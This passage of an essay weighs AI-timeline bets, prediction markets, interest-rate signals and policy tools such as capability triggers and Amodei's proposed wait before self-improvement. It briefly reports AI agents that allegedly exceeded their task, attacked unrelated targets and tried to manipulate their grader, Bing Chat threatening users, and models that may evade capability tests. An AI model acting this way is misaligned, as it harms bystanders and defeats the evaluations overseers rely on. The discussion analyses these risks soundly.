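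He had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very sudden take-off from 30% to perhaps 50%. Readers learned more from this than from his 8% alone, because it showed which of his other beliefs depended on the result.

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, who expected slower progress, offered to bet real money in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones, including an Olympiad gold, high scores on several tests, a robot that could wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They offered to bet at even odds that at most one would happen by 2026. They also offered a bet on 2030 in which an opponent would risk $3,000 to win $1,000, which was worth taking only for someone more than 75% sure that at least two milestones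 would happen by then.

Two people accepted the bet. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December, two years before the first deadline. Barnett later wrote that anyone who knew the tests could have seen how poor their predictions were.

Their concession shows that they had misjudged the tests, but Barnett had never thought that high scores would soon reshape the economy. The offer also did not match the claim it was meant to challenge, which was a forum post's estimate that there was a more than 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away. The post's author could believe that and still refuse a bet that required 75% certainty about something else, so a refusal would have revealed little.

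Barnett had meanwhile taken the optimistic side of another bet, this time against Bryan Caplan. In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's midterm exam in labour economics. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, said that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and bet $500 that no AI would get an A on five of his six latest exams by January 2029. GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on one of them, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. One exam was not enough to settle the bet, but it was a bad sign for Caplan, who had won all 24 of his earlier bets.

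In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave Besiroglu odds of 3:1 that AI would not be able by 2030 to write papers as good as the best few of 2025. He was therefore acting as if the chance was below 25%. By early 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He lost a separate bet about the Riemann hypothesis.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) specifies papers in number theory, produced without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt himself is the judge. The Riemann proof is number theory of the highest quality, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude, so it does not clearly qualify under these terms.

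### How much one bet proves

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%. After the win, an observer who had trusted both equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, moving from 50:50 to 67:33. If no AI had won gold, the observer would have moved only to about 52:48 in Christiano's favour, because Christiano had given that result 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

Bets between people who nearly agree teach observers very little on average. If 16% were the right probability and the two men made many independent bets like this one, Yudkowsky would win about one in six. Each win would double his credibility relative to Christiano, and each loss would reduce it somewhat. An observer would typically need to see nearly 70 such bets before trusting him ten times as much as Christiano. Christiano thought even the factor of two might be too generous, since neither man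 had studied the question carefully and he himself had never worked in the field.

A famous bet from 1980 has the same weakness. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the world's resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. The bet covered $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Their combined price, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

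The bet's result was weak evidence about scarcity, whoever won, because metal prices over a decade depend heavily on recessions and new mines. Many people nevertheless took Simon's victory as proof that he was right. Researchers later looked at every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60% of them, although people became far richer over that century.

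A long betting record is better, but its value depends on how hard the bets were. A writer at Econlib looked at 20 of Caplan's bets and would have expected him to win about 16, because he had taken the more reasonable side. If the bets were independent, he would win all 20 about 1% of the time with an 80% chance on each, but 36% of the time if he had picked bets he was 95% likely to win. Luck also helped, as Caplan bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and won by a month when Britain left on 31 January 2020.

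### Betting on the economy

Caplan and Holden Karnofsky have a bet about AI's effects that runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year, the world economy is at least four times as large as in 2024, or at most half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 1/6, or about 17%. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky thinks his own side would have lost in every previous 20-year period.

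To quadruple in 20 years, the economy must grow by an average of 7.2% a year. At 3% a year, it would be only 1.8 times as large. Caplan will decide who has won, and has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes. Nobody pays if either man dies before the bet is settled. The bet tests whether the world will change drastically. Karnofsky wins whether that change is for better or worse, so his odds don't show how likely he thinks a disaster is.

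The larger and stricter bet was made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on explosive growth in the United States, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real output per person rises by at least 15% within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. At odds of 4:1, they break even on average if their chance of winning is 20%.

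Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), output must be 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a recovery from a slump does not count. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 95, it would have grown by 19%, but MacAskill's side would not win. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. Nobody has put money aside, so the bet relies on the participants' honour. It is still open, and Moll's side can't win before early 2034.

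The document calls 20% the implied probability of fast growth, but this is correct only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettor in both futures. Suppose explosive growth makes someone so rich that an extra dollar matters half as much to him. The four dollars he wins for each dollar staked are then worth only two to him, and he breaks even at 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. For an office worker who expects AI to take her job in a boom, an extra dollar might matter twice as much. She would break even at 1/(1 + 8), or 11%, so she might sensibly bet on explosive growth as insurance even if she thought it unlikely. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to him depends on how much good such a charity could still do by then.

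### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets many people bet on the same question by trading tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 63 cents is usually read as a 63% chance. That was the price in April 2026 in a Manifold market on the terms of Litt's bet with Besiroglu. People on Manifold trade mostly with play money.

Prices become less reliable when traders have to wait years to be paid. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if an impossible event happens within ten years costs 10 cents. A trader who sees the mistake can buy the opposite ticket for 90 cents and collect $1 in ten years, but that is a return of only 1.1% a year. If she can earn 4% elsewhere, she won't make the trade. At that rate, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so the ticket could stay at any price up to 32 cents even if everyone knows the event is impossible. One Manifold user thought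 the price on the Olympiad question was far too high, but complained that betting against it would lock up his money. Paying interest on stakes would largely solve this problem.

Traders also prefer questions with quick, clear answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* complains that sports betting has crowded out questions such as whether AI will be misaligned, which are slow or hard to settle. It also describes traders who predicted events correctly but lost on a technicality in the rules.

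A prediction market could not reliably estimate the probability of extinction, even with perfect rules. A contract that pays if everyone dies is worthless to its owner, who will either receive nothing or be dead, so its price should be zero however likely extinction is. Someone might still buy it to sell later to a more frightened person, but the price would then depend on how frightened traders expect other buyers to be.

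### Would interest rates give a warning?

Investors who lend money for 30 years are betting on the future, even if they never bet explicitly on AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that these investors' behaviour would reveal whether they expected transformative AI. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be very rich in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead. If many people expected either outcome, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

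Economists express this with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *σ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, and *ρ* is the rate at which they discount the future, partly because they might die. With *σ* = 1 and *ρ* = 1%, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A constant extinction risk of 3% a year would add about three percentage points to the interest rate.

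Real interest rates were far below such levels when they published the argument. The 30-year US real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and his colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong.

The formula assumes that everyone knows what will happen. The table applies the same reasoning to a ten-year loan when investors are unsure. In the first case, growth may jump from 2% to 30% after five years. In the second, humanity may go extinct before the loan is due.

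| Chance that investors give it | Interest rate if they fear or hope for explosive growth | Interest rate if they fear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.3% |

A 20% chance would have a hard-to-miss effect on interest rates. A 5% chance would raise the rate by about half a percentage point or less, and government borrowing, ageing populations and other influences could easily hide a change that small. The two columns are also so similar that one could not tell from a rise whether investors expected to become richer or to die.

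There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a study from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. But a disaster that people expect to survive can make them save more. According to the paper, the link between growth and interest rates also weakens if AI makes future incomes more uncertain, or if people care only about being richer than others.

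Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth would affect saving differently. If AI only made today's goods abundant, an extra dollar would matter less in the future. If it also offered new goods, such as twenty more years of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. This objection applies only to growth, since people who expected to be dead by then would have no reason to save for new goods.

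So far, interest rates have moved in the opposite direction to the simple prediction that AI would raise them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds before and after 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

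Under a simple version of the theory, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Either would be a strange reaction to evidence of faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. One is that the gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of their income in bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* introduces work by Howard Kung and colleagues, who suggest that AI could make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances.

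The effect also seems to depend on whether anyone can download the model. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that rates fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of downloadable ones. Investors apparently pay attention to AI, but nobody can yet translate their reaction into a date for transformative AI, let alone a probability of extinction.

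A trader who thinks the market is wrong can bet that interest rates will rise. But a trader who expects extinction profits only if other investors become frightened while she still has time to spend the money.

### Staking a reputation

A well-known researcher may mind being publicly wrong more than losing $1,000. In the reputational bets that Tetlock and colleagues propose, members of rival schools of thought give probabilities for various results and say beforehand how far each result should change people's minds. Scorecards then record whether the losers keep their word or invent excuses. The scorecards are named after the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished theories that lead to successful new predictions from theories whose defenders only patch them up after each failure.

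Suppose one school gives a 60% chance that AI companies will report some dangerous behaviour by 2028, and another gives 15%. An observer who started at 50:50 between the schools should move to 80:20 in favour of the first if the companies report it, and to 68:32 in favour of the second if they don't. This comparison is far more informative than the Olympiad bet because the two schools disagree much more. It also doesn't require either side to lend money or trust the other to repay it.

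It is hard to find questions on which the schools disagree strongly. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet that several years of fast economic growth would come first, but Yudkowsky might have won that bet only just before the end, when winning would no longer matter. The damage to a reputation from being wrong also depends on the audience, and a campaigner whose followers admire boldness may lose very little.

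### The price of a small risk

Bets are most useful for testing people who say doom is likely and close. Someone who really believes there is a 90% chance of doom within four years should welcome the terms Caplan offered Colbourn, provided they can use the money before then and cannot borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

These bets are almost useless for smaller risks. The table shows how much a borrower who has to repay only if humanity survives should be willing to repay in 13 years for $100 now, if the ordinary interest rate is 2%. The two middle rows use the tournament's median forecasts from superforecasters and AI experts, although those forecasts covered the whole period to 2100.

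| Chance of extinction within 13 years | Break-even repayment | Interest rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $129.36 | 2.00% |
| 0.38% | $129.85 | 2.03% |
| 3% | $133.36 | 2.24% |
| 35% | $199.02 | 5.44% |

Raising the estimated chance of extinction from 0.38% to 3% adds $3.51 to the interest a lender would want on a $100 loan. A lender who sees a 3% chance that the borrower will forget, go bankrupt or refuse to pay would want the same extra interest as one who fears a 3% chance of extinction. A larger loan would not make the two risks easier to tell apart, because the extra interest for each would grow in proportion.

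## How far should policy rest on forecasts?

The gap between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction hardly affects the price of a loan, but it can reverse a government's decision. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit of money and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000 units. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the measure saves 0.1 × *p* × 1,000 = 100*p* units on average, so it breaks even at 1%. A minister who trusts the AI experts' 3% should pay for it, and one who trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% should not. In general,

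break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

The table compares three measures that each remove a tenth of the risk.

| Cost | Break-even probability | Average gain if the risk is 0.38% | Average gain if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1% | −0.62 | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | −9.62 | −7 |

The two groups' estimates lead to opposite decisions only on the second measure, so the minister can adopt the first and reject the third without finding out which group is right. Avoiding that question is harder when the estimates are further apart. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics finished at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, and with those estimates they would disagree about all three measures.

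The share of the risk that a measure removes is also a guess. If the second measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would break even at a 10% probability of catastrophe. A measure that made catastrophe more likely would not be worth adopting at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, so they could accept the experts' 3% and still oppose restrictions.

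### Reasons that citizens can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction to restrict what people may do, though not to companies or researchers using them. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes no such explanation, because people can ignore the odds but not a law. Governments can't give this explanation for extinction estimates, because no past cases, theory or track record supports them.

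The argument against basing policy on forecasts is strongest when a policy's burden falls on a few people. A ban on publicly downloadable AI models would hurt the researchers and companies that rely on them, and the government could justify it to them only with a forecast that other forecasters dispute.

People also disagree about whether a given probability is high or low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower. A 15% risk would justify all three measures in the table, while a 0.015% risk would justify none.

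They want governments to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The cheapest measure in the table breaks even at a risk of 0.38%, but at zero risk it loses 0.2 units, so it fails this test unless it brings some other benefit. Better computer security for hospitals could pass, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals too.

One reply is that a government that refuses the second measure also relies on a forecast, and citizens who fear AI could ask it to justify that forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. That rule is reasonable for activities that mainly endanger the people who choose them, but less convincing when the danger extends to everyone else.

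Uncertainty also weakens their own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would raise it. And a policy that works well when the risk is negligible might be far too weak if the risk is high, so governments should check how it would perform in both cases.

The legitimacy argument is a good reason not to pass a costly law because of a survey median, but it is a weaker reason to reject a law that has other support. For example, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents allegedly went beyond their task, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system grading them. Citizens can examine such an incident without having an opinion about extinction.

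### Pascal's wager

The break-even probability falls as the loss grows. Some people include everyone who might ever have lived in the loss from extinction, which could make it a million times larger than the 1,000 units in the example. The second measure would then break even at a probability of one in 100 million. If the loss were infinite, any probability above zero would justify any finite cost.

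Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning in the 17th century to argue that people should believe in God, because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up by believing. Narayanan and Kapoor think a version of his wager strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

The wager can support opposite conclusions. Stopping AI has some tiny chance of saving humanity, and some tiny chance of preventing the invention of a drug that would have saved humanity from a plague. With infinite stakes on both sides, calculating expected value can't show which choice is better.

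But it can be reasonable to act on a small probability. If a part in a nuclear reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a meltdown, engineers would be right to replace it. Most people who worry about AI think the risk is far larger than that. At 3%, the second measure is worth buying even without counting future generations. The reasoning becomes Pascal's only if its conclusion would stay the same however small the probability became.

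The stakes are still large even without counting future generations. A 0.38% chance that 8 billion people die amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Removing a tenth of that risk would save 3 million lives on average, worth $3 trillion even at only $1 million each. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that anyone who takes even the lower estimates literally should support drastic spending. This is why they think it matters so much that no method backs the estimates.

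### Waiting for evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on AI safety in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding such evidence can make it harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose about their products. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

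A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes prove little, because a shuttle that failed on one flight in five would still have a 13% chance of surviving nine in a row (0.8⁹).

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those made in the tobacco and fossil-fuel debates. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can use such demands to delay regulation, but in both cases the danger turned out to be real. Estimating how often waiting is a mistake would also require counting false alarms.

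The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late. The second measure in the table shows how a minister might weigh these two risks. For example, she might think 0.38% and 3% are equally likely to be right.

- If she acts now, her average gain is 100 × 1.69% − 1 = 0.69 units.
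- If she first pays for a study that settles the question, she will buy the measure only if the risk is 3%. Her average gain is half of 2, or 1 unit.

The study is therefore worth up to 0.31 units if waiting does no harm. But if waiting loses more than about a fifth of the measure's benefit, she should act now.

No study is likely to settle the question so neatly. In the adversarial collaboration, learning the answer to one of the best questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. A policy of gathering information first therefore depends on predictions that useful evidence will appear before any catastrophe and that it will change people's minds.

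Casper and colleagues avoid part of the dilemma by proposing rules designed to produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more. Officials could also ask experts Lohn's two extra questions, which are how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

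In September 2026, companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence agreed to let an outside auditor or evaluator check their safeguards and to have a board committee receive the results. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or set a single testing method. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that even mandatory risk reports would reveal much about a company that wanted to game them. He adds that evaluators inside the leading companies have not had full employee access, partly because the companies need to protect trade secrets.

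### Planning for several futures

A government that can't decide which forecast to believe can look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed this approach, called robust decision-making, for problems such as climate change and water supply. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the futures in which a promising policy fails badly, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again.

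Analysts often judge a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that future. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, that testing AI models costs 1 unit and removes 20% of the risk, and that strict limits on development cost 10 units and remove 60%. Another policy starts with testing and adds strict limits only if the tests reveal a high risk. Because the limits come later, the two together remove 55% of the risk. In a future with a 1% risk, testing alone costs 1 unit and leaves an average loss of 8. The total of 9 is the lowest available, so testing has zero regret in that future.

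| Policy | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if it is 1% | Regret if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Testing only | 0.8 | 0 | 31 |
| Strict limits now | 9.4 | 5 | 0 |
| Testing, then limits if needed | 0.8 | 0 | 6 |

The last policy is never the worst choice, and its regret never exceeds 6. Nobody had to say how likely each future was.

The analysts still had to decide which futures to include. If they left out the last column because they thought a 10% risk absurd, testing alone would look as good as the flexible policy, and strict limits would look like a blunder. They also had to predict that tests would reveal a high risk in time. If the tests missed it, the flexible policy would have a regret of 31, the same as testing alone, and strict limits would be safer.

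### Precaution

The Living Library's *Knightian Uncertainty* argues that regulators sometimes face what Knight called uncertainty, where probabilities can't be measured. A common form of precaution is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. In the example above, the worst case is a 10% risk. At that risk, strict limits cost 50 units in total (10 for the limits plus an average loss of 40) and the flexible policy costs 56. A government following this rule would therefore impose the limits at once.

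Applying this precautionary rule requires a forecast of which worst cases are realistic, and restrictions have worst cases too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Someone who thinks that outcome would be as bad as losing control of AI can't use the rule to choose between pausing and continuing.

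Kapoor and Narayanan discuss when precaution goes too far in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think a government needs a stronger justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later governments removed most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

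Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would last. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would backfire if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Their argument for restraint in policy also depends on forecasts of how fast rivals can catch up and how AI will develop.

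Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence, with companies having to prove their safeguards before each new level. Under either rule, somebody would have to predict a model's capabilities before a company trains it.

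### Commitments triggered by capabilities

A company or government can also decide in advance what it will do if AI reaches a certain level of ability. People who disagree about whether or when this will happen can still accept the same rule. Amodei has suggested a system in which a company whose model reached a set level would have to show that the model had specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

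The rule still needs a forecast of how quickly AI will go from the trigger to the point of danger. If ability doubles at a steady rate, a company that needs time to prepare should set the trigger at

danger level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete projects that take a person 2,000 hours, and a company needs 12 months to build safeguards. If the length of project AI can complete doubles every seven months, the company should set the trigger for starting work at about 600 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, which was METR's estimate for early 2026, the trigger should be about 200 hours. At that faster pace, a 600-hour trigger would leave the company about six months to prepare. The tests must also measure ability correctly, and Amodei warns that powerful models may evade them.

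Anthropic's safety policy deals with the problem of lead time by letting a forecast trigger one of its thresholds. The threshold concerns AI speeding up AI research, and it applies if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

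The declaration depended on a prediction that Anthropic's next models would speed up research considerably. This was a sensible use of a forecast because the prediction covered the company's own products over a short period, and the company could act before it was too late. METR had also just estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

But a rule that applies when a company "expects" something should say how sure the company has to be. If lacking extra safeguards when they were needed would be 20 times as bad as the burden of adopting them, the company should adopt them once the chance of needing them reaches 5%. A company that waited until the speed-up was more likely than not would act much too late. Outsiders also can't easily check what a company expects, so it could delay a burdensome commitment by forecasting slower progress.

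### A speed limit for self-improvement

Amodei began calling for slower progress in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

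On 30 November he proposed five elements for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators lasting access to their work. They would also have to meet safety conditions as their models improved, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The case for the waiting period depends less on forecasts than the case for most alternatives, because the wait has little effect unless progress is fast. Suppose a company does no research during a two-month wait. If each generation of models takes a year, the wait makes the cycle 17% longer. If AI has cut the cycle to one month, the wait makes it three times as long. A sceptic who expects slow progress can therefore accept the rule, expecting it to cause little delay.

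In practice the company would continue its research with the previous model during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because the previous model is only slightly worse than the new one. At the 60-day rule's ratio, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's model, and an earlier version of it gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR later estimated. Still, they give reason to doubt that this rule would provide Amodei's extra year or two.

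Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. He thinks the driver should stop. His comparison makes sense if a catastrophe is close and slowing down barely helps. Amodei instead predicts that developers can learn to build AI safely while they continue developing it.

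David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, objects for a different reason. In VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't. A $20 million bill for audits would be minor for a company with sales of $20 billion but would ruin a start-up with sales of $10 million. This would matter less if the law applied only to companies that train the most powerful models, because most start-ups would then pay nothing.

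Sacks had already argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow down without a law. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post, where he says lawsuits and customers already punish companies whose models behave dangerously. He is predicting that these pressures will be enough and that no competitor will catch up while the leaders wait. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits does little to prevent a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and nothing to prevent one that kills everyone who could sue.

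Anthropic's behaviour supports both men to some extent. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Sacks was right that the company could slow down by itself. But this delay is less than a quarter of the shortest one its chief executive wants the law to require, as one would expect if competition limits how much a company will do alone.

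### Resilience

On the day of Anthropic's filing, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whoever or whatever caused it. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay on government intervention that governments could, for example, pay experts to look for weaknesses in the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward people who report them. To prevent biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

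Such measures require little agreement about AI, and they come closest to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's test that a policy should do good even if the risk is negligible.

Resilience policies depend on a prediction that defenders can keep up with attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan support it with the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and resilience works only if society survives the period in which attackers are ahead.

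It also offers much less protection against an AI that outwits every defender at once. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that a risk should not be set aside for being speculative or not yet immediate. Someone who puts the chance of such an AI at 20% will want protections beyond secure hospitals, while someone who puts it at 0.12% may reasonably spend the money on threats that already exist.

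Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred policy, resilience, also faces a political obstacle. They concede that it requires many agencies to work together over years, which the US government does badly. A restriction on a few companies is easier to impose. Choosing resilience therefore requires a forecast about government as well as one about technology.

### A year to agree

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to create within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. He was relying on predictions that a year would be soon enough and that the countries with the most powerful AI would take part. Sacks thinks China would be very unlikely to join a global agreement.

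The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so by its forecast a framework agreed that November might come too late. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, who expects artificial general intelligence around 2050, would think there was plenty of time to negotiate. The two forecasts differ by more than twenty years, but both are compatible with starting now. Talks require little sacrifice, and countries can end them if progress stalls. A treaty that closed laboratories would require far more, and governments would need much stronger evidence before signing it.
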